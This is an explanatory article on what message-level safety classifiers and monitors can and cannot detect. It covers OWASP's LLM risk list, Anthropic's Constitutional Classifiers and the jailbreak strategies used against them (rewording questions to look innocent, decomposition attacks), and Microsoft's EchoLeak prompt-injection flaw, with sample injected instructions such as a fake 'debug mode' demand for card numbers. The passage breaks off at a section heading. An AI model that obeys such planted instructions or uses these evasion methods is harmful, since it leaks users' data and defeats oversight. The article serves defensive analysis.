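# Which AI risks a message-level classifier can detect, and which need other controls

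## What a classifier that reads one message can know

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that take in text and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use them, as do agents, which run a model in a loop and let it act through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around this training, so companies usually add a separate program that reads the traffic and can block it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes these two defences as the typical arrangement for agents.

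The simplest program of this kind is a message-level classifier, which reads one message, without the history or outside facts, and scores it as harmful or harmless. A message is one unit of text that passes into or out of a model: a user's prompt, the model's reply, a tool call (a message in which an agent orders an action, such as sending an email) or the tool's result. The classifier runs at the message boundary, the point where a message enters or leaves the model.

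Some harms are evident from the text of a single message, such as a request for a working bomb design, and a message-level classifier can do a lot to catch them. An email asking a clerk to change a supplier's bank details is routine if the supplier wrote it and fraud if a thief did, and the words can be the same in both cases. A message-level classifier can do very little about this fraud, however good it is, because the text doesn't establish who wrote the email. Preventing the fraud requires either checking the sender's identity by other means or having a safeguard that makes the fraud fail even when nobody detects it.

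### Text in, score out

Operators usually classify messages with a guard model, a language model with extra training as a classifier. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, is a typical one. The operator gives it the text to classify and a written policy listing the kinds of content to stop. The model labels the text "safe" or "unsafe".

To produce that one-word answer, the language model gives every candidate word a probability, so the operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.8, the system lets through a message that scores 0.3 and either blocks one that scores 0.9 or sends it to a human reviewer. A lower threshold flags more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that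 it flags.

Better engineering could close some gaps in guard models. These models often depend closely on the categories in their policy, and the ones Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for an agent that obeys an instruction planted in a tool's result. A longer policy could add that category. But neither a policy nor a more capable guard model can supply a fact that the text does not contain.

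### What a monitor sees, when it judges and how it scores

An operator can give a guard model more than one message at a time. In one set-up, Pramod and colleagues put the whole conversation so far into a single turn and gave that to the guard. The model was unchanged, but used this way it was no longer a message-level classifier.

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor, meaning any system that watches an AI's traffic for harm, by three choices: which part of the record it reads (the view), at which messages it gives a verdict (the cadence), and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score (the scoring function). In their tests, the score is a number from 1 to 10, averaged over repeated samples. Their baseline monitor works at message level because it reads only the agent's current message and scores once per agent message. Their "sequential" monitor reads everything so far and gives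 a score at every message. Another design uses two model calls per agent message, one to pull quotations out of the record and one to score them. Monitors can also score either the content of the conversation or the action the agent is taking. When the attack came through a tool's result, this difference separated nearly perfect monitors from ones close to guessing.

Cadence matters because harm happens at a particular moment. In an example run from the benchmark, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 to trick people into giving up their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong yet, while one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent and could not be recalled. Pramod and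 colleagues give credit only for a first flag that falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the overall goal.

The view can be much wider than one message, and six levels cover the range.

- Message: one prompt, reply, tool call or tool result.
- Exchange: a model's output read together with the input it answers. Classifiers that read whole exchanges already guard some commercial models.
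- Trajectory: the full ordered record of one run, with its prompts, replies, tool calls and results.
- Account: patterns over many messages from one account, or from several accounts with links between them.
- Environment: the system the AI acts on, where an operator can set permissions, isolate networks, require confirmation or keep backups.
- Organisation: the rules, duties and procedures that people follow, such as review before publication, data checks or the escalation of warnings.

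The phishing run looks different at each level. Message 68, read alone, is a tool call that sends an email with data in it, and offices send such emails all day. The trajectory shows where the data came from. The account's history might show the same user starting similar runs all week. A mail server that blocks bulk data sent to unknown addresses would have stopped the theft without judging intent. A rule that a person must approve mass mailings might have stopped it too. Strictly speaking, these last two are not monitors, because they limit what can happen and need not score anything.

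Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue for logging much more than message text. They would record each retrieved document's author, source and age to guard against hidden instructions, together with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. They would also check whether a tool that should return "true" or "false" has returned a paragraph, and whether a document keeps appearing at the top of search results for unrelated users, which may mean that someone built it to attract queries. That last pattern isn't visible within a single session, let alone a single message. Several of their fourteen threat categories, such as a compromised store of model files or a slow drift in a model's behaviour, need not show up in any particular message.

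### The same-message test

We can sort most cases by asking whether the same message could occur in both a harmful situation and a harmless one. If it could, a classifier cannot determine from the message alone which situation it came from.

Three examples from Zhang and colleagues give different results under this test. In the first, an attacker tells a financial agent to discard its safety guidelines, says it is now in debug mode and demands the last ten credit card numbers it processed. Hardly any honest customer would write that, so the message alone is nearly enough to identify an attack. In the second, an agent searches a mailbox and gets back an email claiming that the search failed and asking it to delete the "Project" folder to clear the cache. Zhang and colleagues would have a monitor look for instructions that arrive inside data. Such instructions are suspicious, but people do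 email each other requests to delete folders, so the message is only partial evidence of an attack. In the third, a user asks for help with a novelist's scene in which a character enters a restricted room without the original key. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to slip a forbidden question past a filter, but working novelists ask for the same scene, so a classifier can't tell from the wording whether the user is a novelist or a burglar.

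Whether a classifier can identify a harmful request from one message depends partly on what the operator defines as harmful. A chemist at a defence laboratory may have a lawful reason to ask how a nerve agent is made. If the operator bans the answer for everyone, the classifier can judge the request from its text alone, but the chemist is also denied the answer.

The test also has a formal version. Take all the harmful messages that reach a classifier and write $P(x)$ for the share of them that consist of the exact text $x$. Write $Q(x)$ for the same share among harmless messages. A classifier that reads only the message amounts to a choice of which texts to flag. Call that set of texts $A$. The detection rate is then $P(A)$, the false-positive rate is $Q(A)$, and

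$$P(A) - Q(A) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance between harmful and harmless messages. Given equal numbers of each, it is the smallest share of the harmful messages that you would have to replace to make the two sets match. It is 0 if the sets match and 1 if no message text appears in both.

In the proof, each text $x$ that the classifier flags adds $P(x) - Q(x)$ to the left-hand side. This is a gain if the text is more common among harmful messages and a loss if it is more common among harmless ones. A classifier therefore does best by flagging exactly the texts that are more common among harmful messages, and those gains add up to the total variation distance. Flagging some texts only part of the time cannot do better, because it adds only a fraction of each text's gain or loss.

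A made-up example with three possible messages shows the bound at work.

| Message | Share of harmful messages | Share of harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Build a fake bank page to steal passwords" | 20% | 0% |
| "Write an email asking staff to confirm their login" | 50% | 10% |
| "Fix the spelling in this email" | 30% | 90% |

The differences between the columns are 20, 40 and 60 percentage points, and half their sum is 60. A classifier that flags the top two messages detects 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The gap between those rates is 60 points, which is the limit. Few services could accept blocking a tenth of their harmless messages. If the operator allows a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, the best classifier always flags the top message and flags the middle one 1% of the time, and detection drops to 20.5%.

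The bound does not depend on the classifier's size or intelligence. A better model may come closer to the bound but cannot pass it. Nobody knows $P$ and $Q$ for real traffic, so we can rarely calculate the bound. It is most useful at the extremes, where it is clear without measurement that two kinds of message barely overlap or overlap almost completely.

Attackers can also reduce the distance. Pramod and colleagues use the term "decomposition attack" for splitting a harmful goal into sub-requests that achieve it only in combination. The attacker can reword the sub-requests until each looks like ordinary work. A distance measured on past attacks may therefore greatly overstate the distance for future ones.

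If the classifier reads the message together with its history, the distance between harmful and harmless cases can grow but never shrink, since the classifier could always ignore the history. This is true of the best possible classifier, but actual monitors can still do worse with more to read, since the decisive fact may be hard to find in a long record. Pramod and colleagues cite 2026 work by Arike and others, which found that monitors often do better when they see less.

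### Ten harmful messages in a million

When harm is rare, most of the messages that even a very good classifier flags are harmless. Suppose a service handles a million messages, ten of them harmful, and its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Under the bound, such a classifier can exist only if the total variation distance between harmful and harmless messages is at least 94.9 points out of 100, so the example already assumes that the two look very different.

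On average, the classifier catches 9.5 of the ten harmful messages. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. So less than 1% of its roughly 1,010 flags are correct. To make half the flags correct at the same detection rate, the operator would have to cut false positives to about one in 100,000 harmless messages.

Tests tend to hide this problem because test sets contain so much harm. In the main set of decomposition attacks that Pramod and colleagues use, 582 of 1,165 runs are harmful. With harm that common, the same 95% detection rate and 0.1% false-flag rate would make about 99.9% of flags correct. This is why they leave out the F1 score, a common accuracy measure that changes with the share of harmful items, and instead report how much a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless runs. That limit is closer to 0.1% per message than it looks, because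 it applies to whole runs and a single false flag is enough to count a run as flagged. At 0.1% per message, a harmless run of 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If flagged messages get a slower, more careful check, the classifier is useful, because it has narrowed a million messages to 1,010 that contain nearly all the harm. If a flag closes the user's account, about a hundred innocent people lose their accounts for every guilty one.

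### The OWASP list of risks

To ask which AI risks a message-level classifier could detect, we need a list of recognised risks. The best-known list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that had long published a similar ranking for web applications. For the 2023 edition, a team of nearly 500 experts wrote up 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten (OWASP, 2023). OWASP revised the list for 2025, and the current edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

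The table lists the ten 2026 entries with their earlier ranks. The definitions condense those in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the trade outlet SC Media, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security-training company HackerDNA.

| 2026 | Entry | Definition | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input from a user, document or tool changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
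| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data through a channel that should not carry it | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so a bad output becomes a damaging action | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from a third party brings in a flaw or malicious code | 3 | 5 |
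| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts data or model files so that the harmful behaviour is part of the system | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Weak limits on use allow outages, runaway costs or the copying of a model through its answers | 10 | 4, as "model denial of service" |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong or misleading output looks credible enough for a person or a program to act on it | 9 | 9, as "overreliance" |
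| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract material meant only for the model, such as the developer's standing instructions | 7 | none |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that picks documents for the model let attackers plant or infer content | 8 | none |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 | 2 |

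Overreliance and model theft had their own entries in OWASP's 2023 list but not in the 2025 edition. Overreliance, ninth in 2023, meant that people or systems depend on a model without oversight. The longer text of that entry, OWASP's *LLM09*, recommended rigorous review and cross-checking against trusted sources, which are mostly tasks for people. Misinformation took ninth place in 2025, and OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* treats overreliance as a related issue that makes false output more damaging. The heading now names the model's false output instead of the reliance on it, but the harm still requires both, since a false statement that someone checks and discards wastes only a few minutes.

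Model theft was tenth on OWASP's 2023 list and meant the unauthorised access, copying or exfiltration of a company's model. Since 2025 it has been part of Unbounded Consumption, which Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes as an expansion of the old entry on denial of service. Model theft and denial of service are connected because both need a great many queries. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes two ways to copy a model by querying it: an attacker can collect enough outputs to build a partial replica, or use the model to write training data for another one. A paying customer can therefore copy a model without breaking in to take a file, by sending questions that each look plausible. The 2026 definition in Infosecurity Magazine still includes theft "through model cloning".

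Data poisoning and excessive agency kept their own entries in OWASP's list. Training Data Poisoning was third in 2023, became Data and Model Poisoning at fourth in 2025, and fell to fifth in 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post from Invicti, which sells security testing, the entry now also covers sabotage through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Excessive agency rose from eighth to sixth to third over the same editions as companies moved from chatbots to agents. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. These are properties of the system the developer built around the model, and a tool call doesn't show whether the agent should have had the tool.

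Votes alone decided the earlier rankings. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The security company ReversingLabs attributes these numbers to Steve Wilson, who founded the list, and Invicti gives the same ones. OWASP's September announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents". The vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but that a wide gap between practitioners' beliefs and the evidence should be able to change an entry's rank.

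Practitioners' votes and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but the incident record alone would have left it out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". An attack that a filter or a permission stops produces no incident report, so the count measures what got past the defences and is a poor measure of how often attackers tried. Misinformation received few votes but had many incidents.

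The explanation for prompt injection's low count is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if the attack were rare. Telling the two apart would require figures on blocked attempts, which companies seldom publish. Prompt injection ranks first mainly because of expert judgement, since the expert vote carries three-quarters of the weight.

The 2026 edition's one piece of advice for all ten entries, as quoted by Invicti, is to "[s]top trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should expect the model to fail and limit what it can reach when it does, so most of the work is at the level of the environment. Larry Maccherone, a software executive whom ReversingLabs interviewed, agrees in principle but expects companies to respond by piling up gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because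 the agent produces it afresh on every run. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and tracing their cause. Tracing the cause of a failure requires at least the record of a whole run.

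## Requests for weapons knowledge: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Detailed instructions for making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a message-level classifier is better suited to them than to most other harms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built Constitutional Classifiers for this purpose. The company described the first version in January 2025 and a substantially different one in January 2026.

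Both versions guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on the vast majority of questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs correct, detailed help with nearly all of them. In the paper's illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence probably overstates the protection, because a trick that gets past the classifier on one question may well work on the next.

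### Two classifiers trained from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a simpler example in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

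Sharma and colleagues used a language model without safety training to turn the rules into training data. It wrote questions and answers for every category, permitted and forbidden. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model given descriptions of past attacks generated new attacks. The team added harmless text and trained two classifiers on the combined data, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules, generate new data and train again.

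Users see a reply as the model writes it, so checking only the finished reply would be too late. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The score estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the text so far. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

### Two systems in 2025

Sharma and colleagues reported on a prototype that people tried to break for two months and an improved system that they evaluated mainly with automated tests. The prototype was very hard to break, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable.

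Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype in a bug-bounty programme, and 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got ten forbidden questions about weapons answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model usually includes when answering the same question. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

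None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, and nine contained one that worked on more than six. One report had seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error outside the classifier that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

Many of the best reports used one of two strategies. Some attackers got the model to give very long answers, which earned points on the grading rubric but would not necessarily be much help in making a weapon. Others reworded the question until it looked innocent, which reduces the total variation distance between harmful and harmless messages.

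The improved system covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86%, with only Claude's own training as a defense, to 4.4%, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

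In February 2025, Anthropic also let the public attack a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have updated them after the first success.

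### Reading the reply together with the request

A classifier that reads only the reply can't tell whether "Yes, that amount is enough" is about flour or poison, and without context it can misread text in many less obvious ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers learned to exploit this weakness in the 2025 design.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then reads each new part of the reply together with the prompt. This moves it from the message level to the second of the six levels of view. They found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training when they also gave it the reply.

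To measure the improvement, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older pair of classifiers and offered bounties for breaking either design. Attackers now had eight questions, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answered, each with a score at least half that of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The researchers report this as 2.2 times fewer per query, although the rounded counts give 2.1.

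That ratio rests on very few discoveries. If the two designs were equally hard to break and each discovery were independent, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. However, the methods that worked on all eight questions also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four of the 13 methods against the other design did so, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only such method against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

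Disguising a conversation to get past a classifier also makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on a test of graduate-level science questions, and Claude's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They find this only somewhat reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

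### A cheap probe, then a stronger classifier

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair. Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a way to pick out, with little compute, the few exchanges that need a more intensive check.

They found one inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe turns these into a suspicion score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

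$$s_t = w \cdot a_t + b,$$

where $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The model has to compute the activations anyway to write its reply, so the probe adds almost nothing. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only someone with access to the model's activations can use such a probe, so a company that rents a model from another firm generally can't build its own.

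The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the harmless opening too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position a weight that rises with the probe's score at that point. Harmless openings then have little effect on training, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not get a reply flagged.

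The finished system works in this order:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its reply.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, which is a small Claude model with extra training.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and stops the reply if the result is too high.

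Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores works better than using either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would get the second check and about 500 would end in a refusal. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first screen because each one uses some computing time but the user never notices it.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

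| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Cost relative to the older pair | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to compute. It also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline for that comparison is the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a different set-up and a small sample. Compared with the rebuilt pair of older classifiers, refusals fell by about a third.

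There is less evidence on security. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of the four designs, but one more would have doubled that rate. For the third design, bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

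Even an imperfect classifier helps if it forces an attacker to make many attempts, because repeated attempts show up in the account's history. Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude, according to co-founder Jared Kaplan in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. This account-level monitoring uses the classifier's flags as evidence. It is less effective against harmful work spread over many innocent-looking requests, because the classifier would flag few of them.

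### When a student and an attacker ask the same question

A student who wants to understand how a toxin works and an attacker who wants to use it can send the same message, so the same-message test applies even to weapons knowledge. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger biology skills. It said that the same queries that help researchers could be dangerous if malicious actors could make them.

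A company can avoid the problem by forbidding the answer to everyone, as in the example of the chemist and the nerve agent. In the total variation bound, the student's question then counts as a harmful message, so the overlap disappears by definition. Refusing the student is no longer a false positive, so the false-positive rate can be low even when the policy greatly hinders legitimate users.

How often a classifier disrupts legitimate work depends on how much its policy forbids. Fable 5 launched with a very broad ban, and its classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. These classifiers, together with those for hacking and for attempts to copy the model, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This was a minor nuisance for most users but a much larger one for biologists. Silicon Canals reported that the question "What are mitochondria"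 triggered the biology classifier in journalists' tests, and that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling triggered it on essentially the first turn of new sessions.

Anthropic narrowed the ban in August by rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now go through. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

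Better wording of the rules won't separate some harmful requests from beneficial ones, because the two kinds of project share steps, and requests about those steps can be identical. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom.

Having users explain themselves in the prompt doesn't help much either. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggests that blocked users add context about their legitimate purpose. This may get a wrongly blocked request through, but an attacker can type the same explanation.

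An identity check made outside the conversation can separate the two askers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, describes one model sold under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Life scientists can now apply for the successor to Mythos 5.1 through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same question gets an answer from Mythos and a refusal or a weaker model's answer from Fable, and the account's records determine which of the two a person can use. Vetting shows who the scientist is but can't guarantee how they will use the answer.

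### Card numbers and hidden instructions

A classifier can also recognise the text involved in two of the OWASP risks, sensitive information disclosure and hidden context exposure. But in both cases, some readers should be able to see the same text, so blocking it for everyone is often not an option.

A filter can find a payment card number by its length and its last digit, which a fixed formula computes from the others. But from the reply alone, it can't distinguish a bank's assistant showing a customer her own card number from one leaking it to someone else, because the two replies can be identical. The bank could ban card numbers from all replies and let customers look them up elsewhere, but a clinic's assistant that could never mention a test result would be of little use to patients. It is safer for the database to give the model only the records that the logged-in user may read, so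 that the model has nobody else's results to reveal.

Hidden context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), retrieved documents and descriptions of the model's tools, according to SecureFlag, a security-training company. The operator can compare each reply with the system prompt and block any that repeats a long stretch of it, but a paraphrase or translation is harder to match. A developer who is testing the application may also have good reason to ask for the same text. SecureFlag advises developers to assume that users can discover hidden context, so passwords don't belong there even if the filter is good.

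According to Anthropic, people training rival models used a publicly documented technique to illicitly extract the hidden reasoning that Claude can write before it answers. SecureFlag's examples don't include a model's own reasoning, but this leak is of the same kind, since outsiders obtained text that the company had not meant them to have. An output filter would have had trouble catching it, because customers who ask Claude to work through a problem step by step legitimately get similar text. Anthropic instead restricted what accounts can do. API accounts opened from the launch of Fable 5.1 onwards could no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Existing accounts kept that ability at first, to avoid breaking customers' software, but Anthropic said it would extend the limit to everyone with later models.

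## Instructions hidden in an email: EchoLeak

The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers typed their own prompts. Prompt injection also lets someone with no access to a model attack a person who uses it. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read while working, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Microsoft (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection; in the direct form, the attacker is the user.

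The attack is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one continuous text. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that developers can't reliably label part of that text as instructions and the rest as information. Developers solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the values separately, so that text typed into a name field can't become a command. According to Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing AI agents, OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection says that language models have no clean equivalent.

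### How Copilot could leak a company's files

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and other Office applications. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee has permission to open. The flaw potentially put chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations at risk, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

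The attack began with an outsider's email to an employee, which contained instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot would retrieve the email together with internal documents, follow the instructions, and write a reply that referred to outside content. The employee's application would load that content automatically, without a click, and send private data out with the request.

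Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operates, found the flaw in January 2025, and reported it to Microsoft. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*) that Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss thought Microsoft responded very slowly, partly because the flaw was new and the company had to find the right teams and explain it to them.

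The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Its entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives severity scores out of ten from Microsoft (9.3, "critical") and the US standards institute NIST (7.5, "high"). Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could do some tampering.

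No customer is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, and Gruss knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted them. Copilot's default settings had, however, left most organisations exposed. A victim would have noticed little or nothing, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that no one was harmed. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence, because Copilot runs on its servers.

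### What each message showed

| Message | What the text showed | What made it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's email | A request to gather information | An attacker wrote it, and Copilot would act on it |
| The employee's question | Ordinary work | The search would bring up the attacker's email |
| Copilot's reply | An answer with a reference to outside content | The application would load that content unasked, and the attacker would receive the request |

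The hostile text was in the email, so a message-level classifier could have caught it, and Microsoft already had one to detect injected instructions. Reddy and Gujral report that it would have flagged a crude attempt but missed this email, which read like a request to the employee. Auditors, lawyers and project managers send such requests every day, sometimes in the same words, so the email is only partial evidence of an attack. The sender's address would add a little evidence, but many auditors and lawyers also write from outside the company.

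Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its Prompt Shields classifier, trained on known injection techniques in several languages, is probabilistic. The difference matters because an attacker can try again. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of hostile emails and an attacker sends 100 with different wording. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

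Reading more than the email should help. A monitor that compares Copilot's reply with the employee's question could flag an unrelated reference to an outside address. It could also judge the agent's actions instead of the text, a choice that made a large difference for injected instructions in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. Microsoft's researchers have developed TaskTracker, which, like Anthropic's probe, examines the model's activations. It looks for changes that suggest the model has drifted from its task. These defences are still probabilistic, and Microsoft describes deterministic detection of indirect injection as an open research problem.

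### What the document store admits and returns

Copilot read the attacker's email only because its search returned it. Applications that look up documents for a model often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $q$ is the embedding of the user's question and $d$ that of a stored document, a common measure of how well they match is

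$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The application gives the model the documents with the highest scores.

The formula has no term for who wrote the document or who is asking, so the operator has to control both separately. Failures to do so are a large part of what OWASP describes in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. In one of its examples, an unqualified job applicant hides instructions in a résumé. The company's system stores the résumé without checking it, and when a recruiter later asks about the applicant, the model recommends them.

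The store can also return a document to the wrong person. If several companies share one store, a search by one may return another's files. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, attackers may be able to infer what other customers' documents contain even when login controls are in place. The embeddings also need protection, because an attacker who obtains them can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text.

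In EchoLeak, the store returned internal files to an employee who was entitled to read them. The weakness was that the same search also included an outsider's email. Respan points out that many attacks on the search work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. A message-level classifier cannot detect that a contract has reached the wrong customer, because the right customer would see the same text.

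OWASP recommends data stores that check the reader's permissions before returning anything, and unalterable logs of each retrieval. It also advises accepting data only from verified sources, which is reasonable for a company handbook but hard to do for an inbox, because people need to receive email from strangers.

### What the application does with the reply

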